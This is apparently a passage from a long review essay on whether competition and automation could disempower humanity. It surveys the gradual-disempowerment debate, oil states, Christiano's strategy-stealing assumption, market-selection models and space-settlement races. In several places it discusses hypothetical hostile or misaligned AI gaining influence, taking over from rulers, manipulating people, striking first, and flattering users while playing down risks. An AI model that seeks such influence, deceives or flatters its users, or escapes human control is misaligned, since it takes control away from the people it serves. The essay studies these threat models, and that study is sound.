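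People might also carry values between AI systems. One reader asked Redwood Research whether humans could serve as long-term memory, taking ideas from one conversation into the next. A user who liked a chatbot's persona could do this by posting its messages online, where other people and chatbots would read them. The experiments by Das and by Papadopoulos involved only AI agents, so they don't show how well this would work. *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, a memo from January 2024, conjectures that people could adopt highly contagious value systems, and that how well a value system spreads is only weakly related to how good it is.

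## What happens when institutions no longer need people?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who lose their jobs to AI could also lose their influence. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI fills those roles, competition will no longer favour institutions that treat people well. Kulveit and colleagues think people could then slowly lose control of all three, even if no AI system tried to take it.

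A conference version of the paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguishes explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from the implicit pressure on institutions that can't function without people. Suppose a government wants only revenue, and $100 spent on a child's schooling eventually brings in $150 of extra tax because educated workers earn more. The government will pay for schools whether or not it cares about children, and a rival that doesn't pay for them will fall behind. If AI does most of the work and the same schooling brings in only $20, the government loses $80 on each child, and a rival that closes its schools will get ahead. Voters can still demand schools, but they will have to keep winning the argument against people who want the money for weapons or data centres.

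### Wages and ownership

Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages, so companies make a lot of things that ordinary people want. If AI can do a job more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. The same goes for managers once AI makes better decisions than they do. People would then have no wages to spend and couldn't threaten to strike, and fewer of them would have a say in what companies do.

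Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, finds this part of the argument unconvincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that the income would go to the people who own the capital, and they could have AI systems invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, it would be so easy to make more of them that competition would push those wages down towards the cost of running the hardware, leaving the systems little to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson accepts that wealth would become very concentrated, since only a small fraction of people own much capital.

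Kulveit replied that ownership and taxation both depend on a state that enforces them, so people would rely on the state for much more than they do now. One of his co-authors said that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. The co-author added that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another reader answered that these investment rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they would concentrate wealth among a few investors rather than hand it to machines.

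That answer seems right. The economic argument gives good reason to expect extreme inequality, but much less reason to expect machines to end up with the money. Whether owners can keep their share in the long run is a separate question. People who own very little would depend almost entirely on how the state treats them.

### Soldiers, taxpayers and rebels

Rulers have often shared power when they needed something from the people they ruled. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the research on why. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed mass armies and new taxes to pay for them. Industrialists also came to need educated workers, which made public schooling more attractive to them, although any one factory owner could expect only a small benefit, decades later. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* adds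 that industry brought many workers together in cities, where they could organise unions and strikes, but notes that scholars don't agree on a single theory of what caused democracy.

They disagree about how much rulers feared revolt. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform, is supposed to have said that its aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel doubts that fear was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This is weak evidence, because people can strike or riot without guns.

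AI could reduce each kind of dependence. Automated weapons could replace soldiers, AI workers could replace educated ones, and AI surveillance could make protests easier to stop. AI would also change where tax comes from. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) presents a model in which automation raises tax receipts by less than it raises output, and cites a related result that receipts fall as a share of output when tax rates stay the same, because labour bears much of the tax. Governments could make up the difference by taxing the owners of AI, but that would give them more reason to please those owners and less to please everyone else.

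Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, model what happens if the government represents only the owners of capital, but workers can still revolt. A revolt succeeds if enough of the potential rebels join, and each of them has only a rough idea of how many that is. A worker who joins gives up a wage $w$ and pays a cost $c$, but gains $b$ if the revolt succeeds. The gain rises with the returns to capital, which successful rebels seize. The solution to this kind of game is a threshold:

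$$\theta^* = 1 - \frac{w + c}{b}$$

The revolt succeeds if the fraction of potential rebels needed to bring down the government is below $\theta^*$. With a wage of 50, a cost of 10 and a gain of 100, $\theta^*$ is 0.4. If automation cuts the wage to 20 and raises the gain to 150, $\theta^*$ rises to 0.8, so workers can bring down a government that is twice as strong.

In the model, automation can hurt the owners too. Each company ignores how its own automation affects the risk of revolt, so companies together automate more than the owners as a group would like. A government acting for the owners can limit automation, share some of the income with workers or repress them. Sharing gets more expensive as automation advances, because it takes more to keep workers from revolting, while repression costs the same share of output however much companies automate. Suppose repression costs 10% of output,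 and sharing enough to keep the peace costs 4% today but would cost 15% in a more automated economy. The owners would share today and switch to repression once sharing cost more than 10%. They could then automate even more, because they would have less to fear from unrest.

As capital accumulates, the economy in the model ends up with repression unless repression is very expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak. When the threat is very weak, the owners share, but only because a small payment is enough. If the country starts as a democracy, the owners eventually support a coup.

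The model makes the bleak assumption that the government represents only the owners, but real governments have responded to such conflicts in different ways. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that Mexico repressed miners who feared losing their jobs to machines, while American authorities dealt with the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers. Still, in the model, workers' anger isn't enough to protect them. The model may also understate the danger, because it holds the cost of repression fixed and AI could lower it.

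### Do oil states show what would happen?

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues compare a highly automated country to these rentier states, most of which rely on oil revenue. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who call the danger the "intelligence curse". They named it after the resource curse, the hypothesis that countries rich in natural resources tend to have less democracy, slower development and fewer civil liberties.

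Some versions of the comparison go too far. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most people in states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where oil money pays for free health care and many government jobs. Citizens of those two countries do, however, have little say in how they are governed. If automated countries turned out like them, people might live comfortably but have very little influence, which would still fit the thesis of gradual disempowerment.

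Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross reported in 2001 that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that growing reliance on resources made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder moves to democracy, but only from the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to keep far more of the revenue. If Andersen and Ross are right, the timing supports the comparison, because oil's effect depended on whether the money went to the government.

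But their result is about dictatorships that fail to become democratic, while the worry about AI largely concerns existing democracies. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. But it still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so it doesn't show how a democracy would fare if it didn't need them to.

Von Knebel describes another explanation for the link between oil and dictatorship. In this theory, rich people resist democracy when their wealth is in something they can't move, such as an oil field, out of reach of the taxes that voters might impose. If this is the main reason for the link, AI's effect on democracy may depend on how easily companies can move their chips and software abroad. Owners who could leave would have less to fear from voters, though voters would also find it harder to tax them.

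The oil literature makes it plausible that a government with its own source of income listens less to its citizens. It doesn't show that the effect is large or inevitable, and no oil state has been able to do without people altogether.

### Who shapes the culture?

Culture has always depended on people to produce it and pass it on. A group whose beliefs stopped its members from working or raising children would usually shrink, which limited how far cultures could drift from what keeps people alive and productive. Davidson disputes much of the paper but thinks it makes a great point here. If AI did the work, a country could adopt beliefs that were terrible for its people, even the belief that humanity should die out, without falling behind economically.

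AI systems might also produce most of what people read and watch. Davidson expects people to keep control because they would still be the customers. Those who chose books, films and AI companions that were good for them would visibly do better than those who didn't, and others would copy them. Kulveit objected that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. For example, he said, anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence American right-wing discussion on Twitter, and through it the opinions of Elon Musk, even though he is more than ten million times richer than they are.

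Davidson answered that people would at least own the AI systems that produced the culture. But owners don't always use what they own to benefit their audience. As Kulveit's co-author noted, people already produce clickbait for money, and companies competing for attention would tell their AI systems to produce more.

Another reader approached the same problem using the example of French aristocrats, who read Voltaire even though he attacked their privileges. Some of them came to agree with him. The reader suggested that they tolerated his opinions because hardly anyone who flattered them was as witty. AI could make good writing so cheap that every side had plenty of it. Even if groups that favoured people paid for only 1% of it, their work might be just as engaging as the rest, and people could choose it. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would simply persuade people to give up their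 power. But it also means that people who wanted flattery would never have to read their critics to find good writing.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to cause losses in the others. For example, if companies automate and wages fall, the government has less reason to listen to workers. AI companies can use their profits to lobby for looser rules, which lead to more automation. People who benefit may come to believe that handing decisions to AI is wise or even noble, and vote accordingly.

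Davidson asked why the links wouldn't work the other way. People start out with money, votes and cultural influence, so each could help protect the other two. One of the paper's authors agreed that the economy and culture are closely connected but thought they could easily go wrong together. This feedback strengthens whatever change is already under way but doesn't determine its direction. The case for decline therefore depends on a steady pressure towards it, most obviously competition to automate. Davidson accepts that this competition could shift culture towards handing over control even while people were still rich.

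### When every AI system does as it is told

Davidson's main objection is that in every convincing version of the story, a more familiar problem occurs: either the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they don't do what people want, or a small group of people ends up with the power. He can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would lose control of systems that obeyed them. He grants that everyone could lose power even if researchers solved alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

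Kulveit answered that it depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought, there is no problem, but that is close to true by definition. If it does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes tolerably well, he thinks people could still lose control. An AI system that worked for a tax office would serve that office, and officials would sign what it drafted but might understand less and less of it. Kulveit compared them to the British monarch, who now has almost no say in how much tax the government collects in the monarch's name or how it spends the money. An AI system could instead serve one person, such as the president, but that would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and other people would fight it.

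One reader thought the history of the monarchy supported the opposite conclusion. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II tried again and was deposed, and the French later executed Louis XVI. British monarchs gave up the rest of their powers peacefully with those examples in mind. If power passed from people to AI in the same way, it would look more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss. The example does show that someone can keep a title long after losing the power that went with it, but not that this happens without force or the threat of it.

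Another co-author of the paper described how AI could take power without force. A ruler might accept a deal that made him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which, as agreed, his AI would take over his domain and do as it pleased. Once some rulers took such deals, others would have to match them to avoid losing power in the meantime, even if they cared about what happened later. Davidson replied that a ruler who could get an aligned AI would hand over to one that represented his interests, so the scenario still seemed to involve misalignment. The co-author answered that people may have to choose between the safest AI and the most useful one. Competition could then stop anyone from aligning AI systems even if researchers knew how.

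Davidson also expects truthful AI advisers to warn leaders before it is too late. He thinks the leaders could probably agree to stop, because only a few countries and companies are in the lead and they can deal with each other repeatedly. Kulveit's co-author asked why leaders so often choose bad advisers today, when better ones are available. When Davidson tries to make the strongest case for the paper, he also relies on people choosing bad advice. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds more that adapt those systems for customers. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so fewer companies sell the truthful kind. People who see the danger dislike what is happening and deploy less AI, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks, while the rest come to believe that nothing of value is disappearing.

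He found this more convincing than he had expected but still thinks it unlikely. AI would have to be truthful wherever people could check it, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Also, radical cultural change often happens as older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer.

Both sides think most people could lose their influence, but they disagree about whether the last few hundred people with influence would lose it too. If those few kept it and were generous, a tiny part of their wealth could keep everyone else alive and comfortable. Even then, most people's values would shape what happened only if the few chose to let them.

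### Is it just politics?

Several critics think the problem is real but ordinary. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. *All Watched Over* (2026) accepts that concentrated power could be the default, but denies that technology determines the outcome, since people and legislators can choose how to trade efficiency against safety and individual autonomy. According to *Liberalism Forever* (2026), bad futures tend to look less likely to people who use the tools of economics, political science and law, though liberal institutions may need radical changes to include AI.

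*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) develops the objection furthest. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition, but history suggests that people would notice, organise and fight back. They might do so early, because people react to what they expect from a technology as well as to what it has already done. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of losing control to AI could likewise cause a political upheaval well before AI was able to take control. Jedlička concludes that many futures besides a steady decline are possible.

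This is a fair criticism of the story as a forecast. But resistance doesn't always succeed, and it depends on what people can threaten to do. Conflict is central to the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, and it still usually ends in repression.

In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a more general reason to worry about leverage. He argues that economists look at small changes, while political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. American companies moved much of their manufacturing abroad because it was cheaper, and now most American military supply chains depend on Chinese production. This dependence makes little difference until the two countries come into conflict. Similarly, a family living on payments from an automated economy could be richer than any worker today and still have no way to respond if the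 payments stopped.

Some of Ngo's readers replied that economists have studied threats and commitments for decades, and that a country can pay to keep the factories it might need in a war. A society could also pay to keep people in a few vital jobs, such as those in its army. But it would have to decide to do this while its rivals saved the money.

Davidson suggests waiting because the loss would be gradual, so people will understand it much better once it starts and will have powerful AI to help them respond. Waiting is sensible if people keep their bargaining power in the meantime, but the argument from dependence predicts that they will lose it as automation advances. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* therefore urges governments to start taxing AI use while they still have reasons to care about citizens. Waiting is safer if citizens can fix the problem by voting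 than if they would also need the power to strike or refuse to fight.

Even voters who kept full control of their own government would have to deal with other countries. At a workshop in July 2025, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that technological competition has sometimes pushed states to treat their own citizens worse. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI responded with a result from evolutionary game theory. If only two states compete, they can settle into an equilibrium in which both look after their citizens. The result is relevant because the United States and China lead in AI, though they may not reach such an equilibrium. David Duvenaud, who helped organise the workshop and co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, was not convinced by any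 of the futures proposed there. In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, he described the best available plan as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

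## Can people with good values copy the winning strategy?

Most of the arguments so far depend on the assumption that people with good values compete differently from those without them. But someone who wants a beautiful future could save, invest and expand as hard as the greediest rival, and later spend the winnings on what they care about. If this always worked, competition wouldn't favour greedy patterns.

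*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines when copying the winning strategy would work. The assumption is that whatever strategy an AI with bad values might use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching strategy to gain about as much. This influence must also be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it.

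### The argument from symmetry

The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, ignore it, and then copy that strategy as if they had gone second. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy. The proof doesn't show how the first player should play.

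Christiano applies similar reasoning to the future, building on an argument by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and a hostile AI controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI, and each group could compete exactly as the AI does. By symmetry, each of the hundred competitors should expect about 1% of the final influence, so people should expect about 99% between them. By this argument, people can expect to keep only the share they start with, so if they had already let hostile AI systems take half of everything, they could expect to keep only the other half.

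One reader objected that some strategies work only for whoever acts first. For example, a rogue AI might plan to kill nearly everyone in a single strike that nobody could block. People could match this only by destroying the AI before it struck, which would require knowing it existed. Another reader replied that the assumption is only that people have some equally good strategy, not that they should wait to see what a rival does and then copy it. This reply defends the assumption's logic, but people would still have to find that strategy in time.

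### Eleven ways it could fail

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Several arise because some goals are easier to pursue than others. Developers may find it easier to train AI systems to pursue goals they can check, such as profit, than the goals people actually have. People face the same difficulty when they design institutions. Competitors with simple goals may cooperate more easily. People's values may also drift from one generation to the next, while an AI might keep the same goal indefinitely.

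Unlike an AI, people also have to protect their fragile bodies. An AI might manipulate them, and if they cut themselves off to prevent this, they would lose touch with the world they were trying to influence. Values that are easy to argue for may win more allies than better ones that are hard to explain. Most people want many things besides influence over the distant future, including a good life now.

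The symmetry argument assumes that competitors divide a future of fixed value, but real competitors can destroy some of that value. Suppose the AI with 1% of resources could ruin the world and wouldn't mind doing so. If it demanded a tenth of all influence, people could give in and keep 90%, or refuse and risk losing everything. People with good values couldn't make the same threat convincingly, because they care about what it would destroy. A reckless competitor can also gain by leaving safety work to others. If people used a tenth of their resources to prevent a disaster and the AI used none, its share would rise from 1% to about 1.1%.

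If many civilisations like ours exist inside computer simulations, some of their influence might come from affecting whoever runs the simulations. People may not be able to copy what an AI would do in that position.

Christiano suggests that one of these problems is limited. Suppose people devote only half of their resources to the long term, while the AI devotes all of its resources. The AI then has about 2% of the resources devoted to the long term instead of 1%, but after that the competition continues as before. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a lot about AI risk, called this too glib. If people would wish, after careful thought, that they had cared much more about the long term, they could lose much of what the universe had to offer even from a one-time loss of influence.

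### Copying what nobody understands

Wei Dai's main objection is that people may be unable to copy a strategy they don't understand. Many safety researchers, including Christiano, want AI systems that stay under their users' control and accept correction. Such a system would go along with its user's mistakes, and one likely mistake is rejecting a subtle plan because its benefits are hard to see. A hostile AI pursuing its own goal wouldn't have this handicap, and it could exploit the mistakes that obedient systems go along with.

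Christiano replied that users wouldn't have to choose the plan. He imagines them asking an AI to gather whatever resources would be useful later and keep those resources under the users' control, rather than telling it to start a car company because they have heard that car companies make money. The AI would know as much as any hostile system about which resources mattered. As Wei Dai came to see the proposal, users wouldn't need to understand the AI's reasons themselves, as long as they could judge its plans with help from other AI systems.

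This seems a reasonable answer if the helpers are reliable. But people would then rely on them to reject a plan that looked excellent but quietly transferred control to someone else. Christiano's own "immune systems" face the same problem in detecting influence-seeking.

### Does it matter what the money is for?

Economists have studied the narrower question of whether markets move wealth from some kinds of investor to others. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, examined an economy where some investors predict correctly and others don't. If they are all equally patient, only those who predict correctly survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a much wider class of economies and showed that survival there depends only on patience and beliefs.

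*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains why investors with accurate beliefs win. Each investor is willing to give up wealth in situations they think will never happen in exchange for more in the situations they expect. Once these bets have paid out, the wealth belongs to whoever expected what happened.

In the simplest case, where the same chances apply in every period, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give each investor $i$ a survival index:

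$$s_i = \log \beta_i - \sum_s \rho_s \log\frac{\rho_s}{\rho^i_s}$$

The discount factor $\beta_i$ is what a benefit next year is worth to the investor compared with the same benefit now, so it is close to 1 for a very patient person. The true probability of outcome $s$ is $\rho_s$, and $\rho^i_s$ is the probability the investor gives it. The sum measures how wrong the investor's beliefs are, and it is zero if they are exactly right. Anyone whose index is lower than somebody else's eventually has a negligible share.

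Suppose investors bet every year on an event that happens half the time.

| Investor | Discount factor | Believed chance of the event | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.96 | 50% | −0.041 |
| Mistaken | 0.96 | 60% | −0.061 |
| Mistaken but very patient | 0.99 | 60% | −0.030 |

The accurate investor outlasts an equally patient investor who is mistaken, but the very patient investor beats them both. If their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, the very patient investor spends 1% of her wealth each year and the other two spend 4% of theirs. On average, the very patient investor's wealth doubles relative to the accurate investor's about every 67 years.

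The index doesn't depend on what the investors want the money for. If one were saving to build hospitals and another to make paperclips, neither would drive out the other as long as they were equally patient and well informed. This supports Christiano's assumption, although the model has only one good to spend money on, so it can't represent the difference between hospitals and paperclips.

Values affect how patient people are. Someone who wants to build hospitals for people who are ill today has a reason to spend now, and will end up with less wealth than anyone prepared to wait. However patient they are, someone else could be more patient. A rival that wants wealth for its own sake never has a reason to stop saving, so people who copied it perfectly would never build the hospitals.

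### When the market result fails

The result requires complete markets, where people can bet on every possible outcome. In Blume and Easley's example of an incomplete market, two investors put their savings into an asset that doubles their money. One knows this, while the other believes it will triple. The optimist therefore saves more, and the realist can't profit from the mistake because nobody offers the necessary bet. The realist's share of their combined wealth falls from a half in the first period to about 16% in the fifth and 2.5% in the tenth.

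Real markets are incomplete. Nobody can buy reliable insurance against losing a world war or living under a government that stops respecting property, so the people who best understand those dangers might not get richer from understanding them.

Blume and Easley's result also requires a limit on the economy's total resources. In a growing economy, the outcome also depends on how quickly people's wants are satisfied. Suppose two investors are equally patient and accurate, and the economy grows by 3% a year. Each time an investor's spending doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a quarter of what it was for the first investor, but only to about 70% for the second. The first expects to be richer later and sees little point in saving more, so the second comes to dominate. By Blume and Easley's formula, the first investor's share of spending eventually halves about every 31 years.

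This makes the market result less reassuring. Most people are probably like the first investor, since they value a second house less than the first. A pattern that maximised the number of copies of itself would be like the second investor, or even more extreme.

*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), however, also studies a growing economy and finds that an investor with badly mistaken beliefs can come to dominate if investors' preferences differ even slightly. If their preferences are the same, the market does eliminate mistaken investors, but at realistic parameter values the process is "excessively slow".

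People might also copy the winning strategy imperfectly. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares investors by their regret, which is how far their growth has fallen behind that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. An investor survives only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some fixed amount. If the gap grows without limit, the investor eventually loses almost everything, even if the gap grows more and more slowly. For example, an investor that learns well might fall behind by a factor of only ten over the first 100 periods and another factor of ten over the next 9,900, but if that pattern continued, it would still end up with almost nothing.

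However, the winner in that contest learns which model of the world is right from a list it starts with, so the true model has to be on that list. If every model on the list is even slightly wrong, it loses to a slower learner that assumes less. A hostile AI that was slightly and permanently wrong about the world might therefore lose to people who kept an open mind.

### When copying means joining

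The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued with Christiano about why people who seek power for its own sake would beat patient people who care about human flourishing. Critch imagines two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a subculture develops that cares more about efficient business than about people, and its AI systems do exactly what it asks. The subculture helps its own culture pull ahead, so the other culture lets a similar group take over its businesses. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders of either culture, but the steps add up until even the people who began the process lose control of it.

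Christiano asked where the efficient subculture's advantage comes from, since people who cared about flourishing could invest just as much for future influence. They would want to spend something on people alive today, but he thinks a small part of their initial wealth could give everyone a rapidly rising standard of living. Like the cathedral in the earlier growth example, a cost of that size wouldn't compound.

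Critch answered that people who want more influence will often find it easiest to invest in the efficient companies or imitate them. This would give those companies control over more of the world. Because the companies shared a simple aim, they might also cooperate with one another better than the two cultures could.

Christiano objected that this might explain how the companies kept a lead but not how they got one. He also doubted that they would cooperate. For example, an American widget factory that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose money and be at a competitive disadvantage. Critch replied that highly automated companies could negotiate faster and more creatively than others, and could agree to charge each other lower prices whenever that helped both. Each deal would look good for each company's home country, so nobody would object.

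Christiano's question remains largely unanswered, because ordinary investors could presumably automate their own negotiations. But the symmetry argument leaves out Critch's point that people who invest in a ruthless company acquire only a claim on its profits, not its strategy. If the claim holds, they can spend the money on whatever they value, as the parents in Carlsmith's example can with their security guard. If the company becomes powerful enough to ignore its owners, their investment will have helped it replace them.

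### A race to settle space

Settling space is a severe test of the assumption, because the race could last billions of years and nobody could easily police it. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models this race. Colonists send out "seeds", which settle a star system, grow there and then launch seeds of their own. Hanson assumes that colonists have varied values and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty system, so whoever arrives first gets it.

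Suppose each colony at the frontier founded two new ones on average. Some colonists could then launch their seeds earlier, or send them further, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until there is no surplus left to trade for speed. The colonists who remain at the front are those who solve

$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{such that} \quad \frac{N}{A} \ge 1$$

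where $x$ is the distance between one colony and the next, and $T$ is the time between founding them. Each colony launches $N$ seeds, and $A$ is the number it has to launch for one to survive the trip. At the frontier, $N$ and $A$ are equal, so a colony may grow enormously and still leave only one successor.

Tougher seeds would be very valuable. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a trip, a colony needs to launch a trillion of them. If the seeds were twice as hard to stop, it would need only a million. Colonists who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of developing the places they had reached. Hanson's model therefore predicts vast regions with few inhabitants and plenty of unused resources, which he suggested might explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. He presented his assumptions as reasonable, but not the only ones possible.

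In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that good values would do almost as well as any others in such a race. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, before creating any happy lives.

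The Eudaimonians' main handicap is that their probes have to carry instructions for what to do afterwards. A probe already needs an AI, star maps and a huge library of technology, so Shulman guessed that the instructions might add a billionth to the data. Data is only a small part of a probe's mass, so the extra weight might slow it by about one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts.

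Expanding more slowly would be disastrous in an endless universe, because the faster civilisation would eventually surround the slower one. But the universe is expanding, so only galaxies within a few billion light-years are reachable. Shulman also expected digital instructions to mutate far less than genes, because probes could compare several copies and correct any errors.

The size of the handicap matters a lot. The table shows a simple calculation that assumes the two civilisations start at the same moment, ten light-years apart, and travel at almost the speed of light through space that isn't expanding.

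| How much slower the Eudaimonians are | Delay after 10 billion light-years | Radius of the region they reach first |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | Less than four days | 5 trillion light-years |
| One part in a billion | 10 years | 5 billion light-years |
| One part in a million | 10,000 years | 5 million light-years |
| One part in a hundred | 100 million years | 500 light-years |

Under Shulman's estimate, the region is far larger than anything either side could reach, so they would split the accessible universe about equally. If the Eudaimonians were 1% slower, they would get a tiny bubble inside our galaxy. But if the two civilisations started a million light-years apart, the same 1% handicap would leave the Eudaimonians a region 50 million light-years in radius.

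### Would burning resources buy speed?

Shulman's estimate covers the weight of the instructions, but the Locusts might also gain speed by wasting resources. Carlsmith imagines them burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy, even to make paperclips, would hate to burn it.

Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians would burn resources too, as long as this increased the total they could eventually turn into happy lives. Early in the race, burning one star system might gain them thousands of others. Later, less territory would be left to win, so extra speed would be worth less, and they would have no reason to burn the last systems they reached.

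The remaining disagreement is about how much speed the Locusts gain by burning things that the Eudaimonians would rather keep. If the gain is around one part in a trillion, Shulman is right, and if it is 1%, the Eudaimonians lose almost everything. The answer depends on technology that nobody has built. Carlsmith says some people he knows are very optimistic, but that he isn't an expert on the physics.

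Carlsmith also worries about what happens when the two sides meet. People often tell him that defenders would have the advantage in space warfare, and their confidence surprises him. If attackers had the advantage, the Eudaimonians would have to keep building weapons instead of enjoying what they had settled. Locusts who liked building weapons would have no reason to sign a treaty limiting weapons.

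One of Shulman's readers raised a similar concern about defending captured systems. Shulman accepted that the problem might spoil very long-term plans, such as waiting trillions of years for the universe to cool so that computers could do more with the same energy. But the Eudaimonians could use their resources quickly instead. They would lose some of what they had hoped for, though perhaps not most of it.

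Another reader thought the plan would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it would be easier to program patience into a probe than to find it in a person. He also doubted that many people would pay to launch Locusts, because sending out the first probes would take an enormous effort and a project that would produce only more probes wouldn't attract much support.

### Values that can't wait

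Shulman's argument works best for people who can postpone everything they care about. Buhler (2023) argues in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* that people who want to prevent suffering can't. They could wait to create happy lives, but they would have to think about war before they met anyone to fight, and check in advance whether the programs running their probes could suffer. They would also want strong protection against anyone hijacking their project, because the same technology that creates great happiness could create great suffering. Colonists who cared only about creating happiness could skip all this and leave sooner.

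Even a short delay could greatly reduce a civilisation's share of space. If the two civilisations in the table travel equally fast but one leaves five years after the other, the later one's share of distant space falls from a half to a quarter. If it leaves ten years late, it gets nothing, because its rival has already reached its home system. Unlike the one-off cost of the cathedral, a single delay can leave colonists with nothing, because territory goes to whoever arrives first. But if the civilisations started a million light-years apart, a ten-year delay would hardly matter.

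People who worried about suffering could instead join a faster project and push for more caution. Buhler expects that those who pushed hard would slow the project down and lose their places in it, leaving only those who had stopped objecting. He considers the direction of the effect almost obvious but is very unsure how large it is. One reader suggested that the effect could reverse, because a civilisation that hated suffering enough might deliberately set off a physical catastrophe that spread at nearly the speed of light, and no rival could stop it.

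Protecting one's values may take time. An essay on whether values and competition will ever "decouple" argues that this becomes a problem when competitors design their successors. Those who want their successors to share their values have to check each new design carefully, while those who are happy for any successor to inherit their power can experiment freely. The essay compares this to countries that founded colonies which later broke away. Some became very powerful, and their parent countries influenced the world through them, though not always as they would have chosen. The essay gives competition at least a 30% chance of continuing to shape values indefinitely.

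Shulman's point about correcting errors is only a partial answer. A probe that copies itself exactly can check that its instructions haven't changed. But a civilisation that wants to keep up with its rivals may have to build minds more capable than its own, and it can't learn whether a new kind of mind will want the same things by comparing copies. The Eudaimonians might need only exact copies if technology reaches its limits before the race begins. If important discoveries continue during the race, they will have to either fall behind or trust successors they don't fully understand.

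## Would a world shaped only by competition contain anything of value?

If the Eudaimonians lost their race, competition alone would decide what kinds of mind filled the universe. The winners would be very capable, and they might still love their friends or enjoy music if that helped them win. Bostrom thinks nobody can count on this. Robin Hanson expects the winners to be fairly happy. The AI researcher Beren Millidge goes further and argues that competition created much of what people value.

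### Will progress continue?

Evolution has turned single cells into creatures that can think and love, and over the last few centuries people have become much richer and lived much longer. Someone might conclude that evolution will keep producing good outcomes. Bostrom calls this the Panglossian view, after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that all is for the best.

One objection is that the progress may have been luck. Suppose life dies out on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it starts, before anyone evolves who could wonder about its history. Everyone who does wonder must live on one of the remaining planets and will look back on a long run of success. They would see the same thing if life nearly always succeeded, so they can't tell from their own history how likely success was. But this argument mainly concerns the evolution of intelligent life. People could already wonder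 about their origins when most of them were poor and died young, so the argument doesn't explain why their lives have improved since.

Bostrom's other objection also applies to recent progress. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. He thinks this depends on children growing up slowly and on people not wanting to have as many descendants as possible, which he calls an evolutionary disequilibrium. Neither would necessarily limit the number of uploads, which are detailed computer simulations of particular people's brains and could copy themselves almost instantly. If the number of uploads doubled every month while the economy doubled every year, an average income of $100,000 would fall to about $49 within a year. It would keep falling until uploads could rarely afford to make more copies.

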